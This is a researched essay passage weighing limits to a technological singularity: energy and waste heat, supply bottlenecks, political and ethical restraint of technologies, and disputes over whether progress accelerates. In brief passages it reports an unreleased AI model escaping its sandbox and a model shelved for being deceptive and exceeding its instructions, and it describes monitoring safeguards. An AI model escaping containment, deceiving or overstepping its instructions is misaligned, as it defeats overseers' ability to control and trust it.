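Life would become unbearable well before the last row of the table. At 5,000 TW, waste heat would warm the planet by about 2.5°C. Energy use would reach that level in 247 years if it grew by 2.3% a year, or in eight years if it doubled every year.

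The starting figures hardly affect these dates. *Macroeconomic dynamics* puts human heat at 23 TW instead of 18, which shortens the 387 years to 376. Murphy's original version, *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), started from 12 TW and still used up the available sunlight in about 400 years. The growth rate matters far more, and Murphy doesn't expect 2.3% to last. He says the exercise illustrates how absurd it is to extend past growth indefinitely, and notes that growth in energy use has been slowing for fifty years.

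If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would rise only by about half by 2045, so the calculation has no bearing on a singularity in that year. Energy use would reach the limit soon only if it accelerated along with technology. If it grew by 30% a year, the rate at which Erdil and Besiroglu call economic growth explosive, it would match absorbed sunlight in 34 years.

Even then, the ceiling would not prevent explosive growth, because energy use would have to grow thousands of times over before reaching it. A society that had grown that much would probably have had its singularity already. This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's view that physical limits are too distant to constrain growth. Machines could also move into space, where their heat would not warm the Earth. Murphy calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the Sun's entire output in roughly 1,350 years, but if it doubled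 every year, it would reach that level in about 44 years.

### Does efficiency break the link?

The natural reply to Murphy is that computing can improve without using more energy. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet electricity use at data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025. Together, these figures suggest that those data centres did the equivalent of about fifteen times as much work as the year before. Part of the increase came from harder tasks. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple text query.

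Computing can therefore grow much faster than its energy use, as Kurzweil's reply requires. But greater efficiency did not reduce total energy use, and may have helped to increase it through what economists call the rebound effect. If a delivery firm's vans start using half as much fuel per mile, the firm saves half its fuel by driving the same distance. If the cheaper miles lead it to drive 50% farther, it saves only a quarter, and if it drives twice as far, it saves nothing. The AI figures don't show how much of the growth in energy use was rebound, since AI also became more capable and investors were putting large sums into it.

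In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, imagines a superintelligence in an economy where governments barely regulate firms and the fastest-growing firms displace the rest. He assumes the technology has almost unlimited abilities. With enough energy, it could recover metals scattered through the environment and make substitutes for overused plants and animals. All resource shortages would then reduce to a shortage of energy.

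Pueyo expects environmental limits to loosen just after superintelligence arrives, but thinks faster growth could soon use up the gain. The arithmetic supports him, since a thousandfold improvement in energy efficiency would allow about 300 extra years of growth at 2.3% a year, but only ten if the economy doubled annually. He concludes that extreme efficiency could cause an extreme rebound in resource use and widespread damage to ecosystems.

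Pueyo's conclusion depends heavily on the political part of the thought experiment. A government that capped emissions or taxed energy would weaken the rebound, because using more would no longer be cheap. He doubts that governments would manage this, since globalisation keeps moving power from them to markets. He also makes two concessions. Economic output might keep growing through online services without using more resources. And intelligent machines might keep getting more capable after resources had stopped their numbers from growing, as mature ecosystems often develop species that process more information after the ecosystem's total production levels off.

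Murphy doubts that the wider economy can rely on efficiency gains for long, because electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He then supposes that energy and material use stops growing when half the economy depends on it, while the economy continues to grow tenfold each century. Food, energy and materials would make up only 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy finds this ludicrous, because necessities in limited supply would be almost free, and one person could buy them all and raise the price. If their share could never fall below a quarter, the economy could only double, over about 30 years, before it stopped growing.

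This is Baumol's argument applied to energy instead of string quartets. Its weak point is the figure of a quarter, which Murphy admits is arbitrary. Farming makes up only about 1% of the American economy, although nobody can live without food. Murphy could answer that farming's share shrank because farmers produced more, which his scenario rules out, but a population that has stopped growing doesn't need more food each year.

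In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), the geophysicist Dorian Abbot and the law professor Anup Malani combined physics and economics in a model to estimate whether and when waste heat would limit growth. They calculated that productivity gains at their historical rate could support economic and population growth totalling 1.2% a year. When they varied their assumptions within a plausible range, waste heat either never constrained growth or did so within a few hundred years. Both faster and slower population growth could postpone the limit, the former because more people produce more innovation. The results are too sensitive to the model's assumptions to predict when growth will end, but they don't support the view that waste heat will limit it by 2045.

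Murphy's economic argument also concerns only economic growth, not the singularity itself. He writes that an end to growth "need not translate to an end to innovation". In Kurzweil's model, progress would remain exponential even if a stagnant economy stopped increasing its spending on computing.

### Waiting for power and equipment

Slow supply is already affecting AI. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large "AI factories" have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running continuously, they would use about 440 TWh a year, most of the expected increase.

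These quantities are still modest. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts the world's electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. The projection implies growth of nearly 16% a year. If that continued, data centres would use as much electricity by about 2053 as the world did in 2025.

Apart from local opposition, the main obstacles are grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the manufacturing stage that joins processors and memory into a working unit). *The IEA Weighs in* gives typical waits of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory. Manufacturers are expanding existing factories but wary of building many new ones. Their caution makes sense, since a turbine factory takes years to pay for itself and the AI boom might not last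 that long.

Some developers have tried to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of capacity, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The plant also needs gas turbines, which are among the scarcest equipment. Kurzweil's comparison of obstacles to stones in a stream fits badly here, because developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection then face a shortage of turbines.

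Still, these bottlenecks are delays, because manufacturers already know how to make every item on the list and high prices give them a reason to make more. The IEA thinks the bottlenecks make very rapid growth less likely before 2030, but that investment in removing them could lift demand above the agency's central projection afterwards.

If the factories never caught up and could supply only enough equipment for an extra 100 TWh each year, data centres would use 985 TWh in 2030, almost exactly what the IEA projects. By 2045 they would use about 2,500 TWh, compared with 8,800 TWh if growth had continued at nearly 16% a year. If the energy needed for each calculation halved every two years, far more slowly than the recent fall for AI tasks, this shortfall would delay the growth in computing by less than four years.

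Slow supply is a bigger problem for the fastest forecasts. If AI's energy use doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold during a single five-year wait for a gas turbine. That growth would require people or machines to build power plants and chip factories several times faster than people do now. Construction speed would therefore limit an energy-intensive intelligence explosion long before waste heat did.

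## The ethical and political case: regulation, refusal and consent

A company with turbines and chips still needs permission to build and people willing to accept what it makes. Treder was right that politics will not disappear, but how much politics slows a technology depends on how people restrain it and whether the work can move elsewhere.

### How societies slow a technology

Approval rules require developers to justify a product before they sell it. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a US drug reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Approval rules also delay good drugs, but that harm is harder to see because nobody can name the patients an earlier decision would have saved.

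Liability makes a company pay after harm occurs, and it can drive products off the market even after regulators have approved them. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several American manufacturers to stop selling whooping-cough vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without a trial.

Ethical limits on experiments can slow invention. Since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which American judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors, medical researchers have increasingly had to obtain volunteers' informed consent. An AI might design a brain implant in an afternoon, but volunteers would still need time to decide whether to join a trial, recover from surgery and find out about side effects. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, so his timetable depends on such trials. The delays can be modest, though. In 2022, US regulators rejected Neuralink's request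 to test its brain implant in humans. They approved a trial in 2023, and the first patient received an implant in January 2024.

Consent is a bigger problem for a whole society than for an individual. A patient can refuse an implant, but nobody can opt out of an intelligence explosion in another country, and no existing procedure lets eight billion people agree to one. This lack of consent is a good reason to want restraint, but it doesn't make restraint more likely.

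Customers can also refuse to buy a legal product, and neighbours can refuse to accept the data centre it needs. The neighbours get the noise and the power lines, while the benefits go to users all over the world. A few hundred people with a strong reason to attend a planning meeting can therefore have more influence than millions with a mild interest in faster software.

Workers who expect to lose from a technology may fight it, with mixed results. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines from 1811, but the government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. American dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of East and Gulf Coast ports until 2030. The dockworkers controlled a bottleneck, since most of the cargo had no other way into the country.

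Developers sometimes hold back by choice. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on safety rules and went back to work. The pause was short, and genetic engineering grew quickly afterwards.

### Lanier's case against self-driving technology

All these methods assume that people decide what gets built. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) complained that many of his colleagues no longer believed this. He agreed with them that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes, but he thought that whatever happened would be "the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". He called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

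Lanier's example was credit scoring. Americans borrowed money they didn't need because they knew it would improve their scores. In his view, they were making themselves stupid so that simple software would seem smart. People had given up some of their own judgement without the software seizing any power. Lanier later told Thought Economics that technology is "a social structure that people act upon the universe through", with incentives and rules that determine its effects.

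This is a good answer to a developer who says that nobody is responsible for what comes next, but a weaker one to Kurzweil, who can accept that people make every decision and still predict the result. Every driver in a traffic jam chose to drive, but no single driver can end the jam, and a forecaster can predict another one tomorrow with some confidence. To refute a prediction of steady acceleration, Lanier needs cases in which enough people changed course together.

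He also made a technical argument that software would hold hardware back. His old laptop could index all its files in about an hour. Ten years later, a much faster laptop needed all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections. He concluded that computers would not become superintelligent engineers and that humans would stay in control.

Later events have weakened this argument. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicted that AI models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models. By then, one of the company's unreleased models had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Lanier's point about responsibility still holds, because people built that model and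 then decided to slow down.

### Four technologies that people held back

| Technology | Who restricted it | How far cost was the cause | How long the effect lasted | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Governments, regulators and voters in several rich countries | Largely, for new reactors; much less for early closures | Since the 1970s, with some reversals | France and South Korea, later China |
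| Human reproductive cloning | National laws, funders and scientists | Hardly at all | Since 1997 | Animal cloning and stem-cell research |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | EU governments, supermarkets and shoppers | Very little | Since 1998 | Mainly the Americas |
| Supersonic passenger flight | The US Congress and aviation regulators | Largely | Overland ban from 1973; no airliner in service since 2003 | Nowhere, apart from military aircraft |

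American utilities had already cancelled dozens of planned nuclear reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for the decline of nuclear power. They cancelled them because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing and construction had become expensive. Some of the construction cost was political, since regulators changed safety rules while reactors were half-built and contractors had to redo the work. The technology did not have to stall, since France adapted an American design and built more than fifty reactors.

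Early closures of reactors are better evidence of a political limit than a lack of orders for new ones. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, although they still worked and their owners had paid most of the cost decades earlier. But new reactors can be expensive even with political support. Two reactors in Georgia had strong state and federal backing, but they opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%, while China has become the main builder of new reactors.

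Human cloning is the clearest case of ethical restraint. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within days, and dozens of countries later made reproductive cloning a crime. The United States still has no federal ban, but no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby anywhere. Cost can't explain that, since a rich customer could pay for an attempt.

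Safety explains much of why the ban on human cloning has lasted nearly thirty years. The Scottish team made 277 embryos to get one lamb. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers, and only two babies survived. Few doctors would put women through that. The ban has also lasted because it affects few people, since most couples who need help having children can use other treatments. The norm against altering babies' genes was more tempting to break, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke it in 2018 and went to prison in China.

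When Europe restricted genetically modified crops, work on them mostly moved elsewhere. EU governments stopped approving new ones in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, a maize grown mainly in Spain. Cost was not the obstacle, since American farmers had switched to modified maize and soya within about fifteen years. The chemicals company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina in 2012.

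Europe's refusal also affected other countries. Zambia turned down modified maize as food aid during a food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. But Europe imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its animals, so its farmers depend on a technology that most of them can't use. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants. Over the previous 27 years, modified crops had spread to about 200 million hectares worldwide.

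Supersonic airliners had political and economic problems. Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973 because of the noise. Concorde could still legally fly at full speed across the Atlantic, but only British Airways and Air France ever bought it. It burned about as much fuel on the crossing as a jumbo jet carrying four times as many passengers. The ban removed domestic routes that might have justified a larger production run, but fuel costs and fares would have kept the market small anyway. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for only seven months. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban.

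These four examples show that restraint can last for decades, but not how often it does, because all four are technologies that people did hold back. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering in 1976, but only for about seven months, and the city is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### Why rivalry makes restraint harder

Kurzweil compares regulations to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. This comparison fits modified crops well but cloning badly. Vinge's objection is better because it explains why the work moves elsewhere. A country or company that holds back loses ground to one that does not. The strength of this objection depends on how much a rival gains by going ahead alone.

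Suppose two AI companies each have to decide whether to pause. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, in billions of dollars, after allowing for the risk of accidents:

| One company's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 2 |
| Continue, if a lead is worth little | 8 | 5 |
| Continue, if a lead is worth a lot | 13 | 5 |

If a lead is worth little, the company should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to pause. Both companies do best if they pause together, and only pessimism stops them. Lanier is right in this case, because believing that nobody can stop the race is enough to keep it going. He made a similar point to UnHerd, saying that how people describe AI can affect their ability to handle it.

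If a lead is worth a lot, each company earns more by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get $5 billion each, although they would get $10 billion each if both paused. More trust doesn't help in this case, but a $4 billion penalty for continuing would. Continuing would then be worth only $9 billion if the rival paused and $1 billion if it continued, less than pausing in either case. It is difficult to find someone who can impose the penalty on both companies, especially if they are in rival countries.

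OpenAI also argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It wants every developer to pass the same safety checks before going beyond agreed limits. OpenAI has an obvious interest in slowing its competitors, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

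AI is also harder to stop than a single product because it has so many uses. Lawmakers can ban cloning by prohibiting one procedure that few people want. But the same AI model can help a doctor, a programmer and a criminal, so banning it would deprive all its honest users and give them a reason to oppose the ban. A ban is also harder to enforce once a developer has published the model, because anyone can copy it.

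Still, rivals have sometimes held back from technologies that mattered far more to them than supersonic flight. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them today. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, and training the largest AI models similarly requires huge data centres and chips from very few factories. Work that can be done on a small scale is easier to hide. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. An international limit on the largest training runs therefore looks feasible, but a limit on research into better algorithms would be much harder to enforce.

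### Measures that changed AI development in 2026

OpenAI provided the clearest example of restraint by a developer. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI said that, as part of this slowdown, it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

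The new safeguards will also add lasting overhead. Automated monitors check the models' activity, and staff are supposed to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Even if the same overhead applied to everything the company did, it would delay progress only once, by about four months at the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil reports for computing per dollar, and would not reduce the rate of growth afterwards.

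OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. On 28 September it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the decision as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures could catch up.

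GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so users waited about a month longer than planned for a new model. OpenAI held back a finished product while its rivals kept releasing theirs, which is evidence that some restraint is possible under competition. But the delay also shows how short such restraint can be. The motive was partly commercial, since few businesses want to pay for a model that deceives them. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

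A longer pause would require other companies to join. Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that rivals might be hard to persuade. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. Because shortages and safety worries were pushing the company in the same direction, it is difficult to say how much effect either would have had alone.

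Governments also had some direct influence. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request covered who could use the finished model and when, not whether OpenAI could train it.

Local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to the research project Data Center Watch. A blocked project may still be pursued in another form. After the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, the developer pursued it outside the city with a cooling system that would use far less water. By November 2026 the opposition had become a national concern for investors, who worried that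 the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*.

School bans have much less effect on what companies build. In September 2026, New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. These are the country's two largest school districts, but together they teach fewer than 3% of its public school pupils, and most of those pupils can still use a chatbot at home. The bans slow the spread of AI in classrooms but would cost AI developers little revenue.

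### Declarations and talks

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A week later, AI executives who met at the White House signed an accord to police themselves. Euronews (2026) described the accord as "morally binding" in *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, but such an accord leaves each company to decide whether it has complied.

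The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies as signatories and says others may still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

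The signatories promised that developers would have ways to shut down models under their control, even during training, and that governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels. But developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories set no common limit on risk. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the effect of that promise depends on how demanding a country's standards are, if it has any. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

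Britain wants to go further. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The plan, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 is a more useful forum than Paris was because the United States and China are both members, but their membership will also make it harder to agree on anything strict. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now the proposal doesn't restrict British developers either.

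The talks between the United States and China matter most to the rivalry argument, because each country's fear of the other is the usual reason for refusing to slow down. In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two as moving apart. But in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement.

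None of this limits what either country can train, but similar steps have led to real limits before. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, which restricted no weapons. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections.

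## Has technological progress been accelerating?

If cost, politics or a shortage of easy ideas were already holding technology back, the historical record should show it. Kurzweil and his critics disagree about whether it does, largely because they measure different things.

Transistor counts and computing prices track a single technology. Patents and lists of inventions count new ideas, whether or not many people use them. Economic output reflects what people gain from technology, but also the effects of schooling, trade and investment. Milestone lists depend on someone's judgment of which events changed history. These measures can give very different results. Over the fifty years to 2022, transistor counts rose 33-million-fold, while the value Americans produced in an hour of work rose less than threefold.

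*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a paper from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), found that trends differ even within computing. Computations per dollar kept growing exponentially, but processor clock speeds did so only until 2004. Memory chip capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, but growth then slowed, and capacity took from 2006 to 2010 to double. Hard disks got steadily cheaper for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011 and prices rose.

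### Kurzweil's milestone chart

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, the horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened and the vertical axis shows the gap before the next one. The gap following the origin of life was two billion years, and the gap following the personal computer was fourteen years. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line.

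On a line like this, the gap between one event and the next is a roughly constant share of the time from the first event to the chart's date. If the share is half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and the number of events grows without limit as the chart's date approaches. This is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects. His line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to 2005 for Washington Monthly, he found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

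Kevin Kelly drew a more general conclusion in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that such a chart puts the singularity at whatever date someone draws it, so Benjamin Franklin could have found one coming in 1800. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, lists dates for a set of milestones that Kurzweil also charted, and they support Kelly. The table shows the wait after each milestone as a share of the time left before the chart's date:

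| Milestone | Chart drawn in 2000 | Chart drawn in 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy and city states | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals | 63% | 73% |
| Renaissance and printing | 59% | 93% |
| Industrial revolution | 55% | – |
| Modern physics | 50% | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 90% | – |

Franklin's line would have been almost as straight as Kurzweil's. The last figure in each column is high only because the latest milestone was recent when the chart was drawn.

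In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated his objection to extending the line and said he had meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He added that a smooth curve can still have sudden effects. When the internet's predecessor grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic chart but mattered far more.

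The reply is fair, because events at regular intervals would have produced a flat line. The events on Kurzweil's list do come faster and faster, but his choice of events is still open to doubt. To show that the pattern did not depend on his choices, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration.

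Modis, who collected those lists, acknowledges their weaknesses. Only twelve were independent. One came without dates, so he filled them in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

Even better lists of important events would share a bias towards the recent past, which averaging them wouldn't remove. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that people and history books give equal space to longer and longer stretches of time as they go further back. The last eighty years might get one chapter, the previous 160 years another, and the 320 before that a third. Important events would then seem to come faster towards the present, whichever century people were writing in.

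Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at the start of European printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the sequence would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber had found a similar pattern pointing to 2040, but warned that he might be biased because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see it. Modis also questioned his own choice of milestones after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet.

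Memory could explain much of the milestone chart, but not the falling price of computing, which people can check against old machines and catalogues. For measured quantities like this, people dispute whether growth is exponential or the early part of an S-curve.

### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Modis argues that every exponential in nature turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. The logistic curve is

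X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the date when growth reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀ it is almost the same as the exponential E = M·e^(α(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives a simple rule:

X/E = 1 − X/M

The S-curve is therefore below its matching exponential by exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached.

| Share of ceiling reached | S-curve below exponential | Exponential above S-curve | Growth still to come |
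|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 times |
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 10 times |
| 13% | 13% | 15% | 7.7 times |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 4 times |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 2 times |

Modis thinks most people would notice the difference once the exponential was 15% higher than the S-curve. That seems optimistic. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by 15% in less than five months, so an error of a few months in the dates could hide the gap. Forecasters also don't know the matching exponential in advance, so they adjust one to fit the data. In Modis's own example of American oil, an exponential fitted total production well from 1859 to 1951, when the S-curve had reached about 20% of its ceiling.

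Modis also estimates where the ceiling is. Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis points out that exponentials have no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes. But he allows that growth may begin to affect society seriously at some point, which he places at about 10% of the ceiling, by analogy with a tree seedling that is still vulnerable to rabbits below a tenth of its full height. In his examples of oil, chips and population, that point came at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. A trend now at that point could therefore grow only about tenfold before reaching its ceiling.

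The argument assumes that a technology can't transform society while it is still far below its ceiling, and chips are a counterexample. Modis expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold after he wrote. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. The comparison is rough because the H100 is a different kind of chip, but its transistor count is well above his limit.

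He was also wrong about the internet. He thought American use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population and that use outside the United States and Europe would level off at 33%. More than nine in ten Americans now use it, and by 2022 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. But his method has had successes. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of American deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, and the next ten years of data followed his curve.

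Kurzweil usually answers that a new technology starts another S-curve when the old one flattens. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), the investor Steve Jurvetson likewise describes a single technology as an S-curve but computation as a whole as a pure exponential. Modis replies that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he adds that slow periods separate one curve from the next.

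Larger S-curves may well exist, but early data provide very little information about their ceilings. Modis himself estimated a ceiling for world population of about 9 billion people using data since 1950, but 1.75 trillion, almost 200 times as many, using data from the time of Christ to 2000.

### Modis's missing milestones

Modis had a more direct test of acceleration. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones on his list are about equally important, then

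change introduced = constant / years to the next milestone

so shorter waits mean faster change. He fitted both an exponential and a bell-shaped curve (the growth rate of an S-curve) to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet in 1995. The exponential predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 it would have produced one every six days. The bell curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078.

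*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reports that none of the five expected milestones had appeared when Modis checked for a 2021 conference in Prague. Kurzweil's claim that the pace of change doubles every decade leads to much the same expectation. If the change from 1950 to 1995 amounted to one milestone, a pace that kept doubling would have produced about five more by 2021.

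The result is awkward for Kurzweil, but Modis both made the forecast and judged whether it had come true. He had counted the internet and the sequencing of the human genome together as one milestone. Someone else could combine smartphones with gene editing and find another milestone around 2010.

Modis has since changed the count himself in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which treats the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. This milestone came ten years earlier than the bell curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential had. He also replaced the old list with 14 milestones in human history, starting with fire. He asked more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions, and took 25 of the 128 events behind the new list from ChatGPT after checking and editing them.

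A new bell curve puts the next milestone around 2050, with change near its peak now and declining afterwards. The dates on the new list give these waits:

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | Industrial revolution | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | Modern physics | 103 |
| Modern physics | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | Internet | 46 |
| Internet | AI | 28 |

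The latest interval between milestones is the shortest so far. By the measure in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), change has held steady once but never slowed, and the decline appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve. Modis reports that the curve explains 98% of the variation in the data, but he also says that the milestones before the Renaissance barely affect its shape. He is therefore fitting three parameters to about five useful points.

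Modis supports the bell shape with an analogy from physics: cream and coffee are simple to describe before they are stirred and after they are fully mixed, with the most complicated swirls in between. But the Earth, unlike the cup, gets new energy from the Sun every day. His point about population is more useful. The yearly increase in the number of people peaked around 1997, and he expects innovation to peak about 25 years later, when the children born then have grown up. This would slow progress if people remained the only inventors. Even so, Modis now calls it an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

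### Six technologies that grew faster than exponentially

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, found that growth had been speeding up. They studied data storage, transmission and calculation, measuring both performance and performance per dollar, which gave them six records. Five of these began in the nineteenth century. Using only the machines that set a new record, they fitted the curve

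y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and slope, and λ determines the shape. When λ approaches zero, growth is exponential. When λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic and the doubling time shrinks steadily to zero. In all six cases λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so they rejected the exponential.

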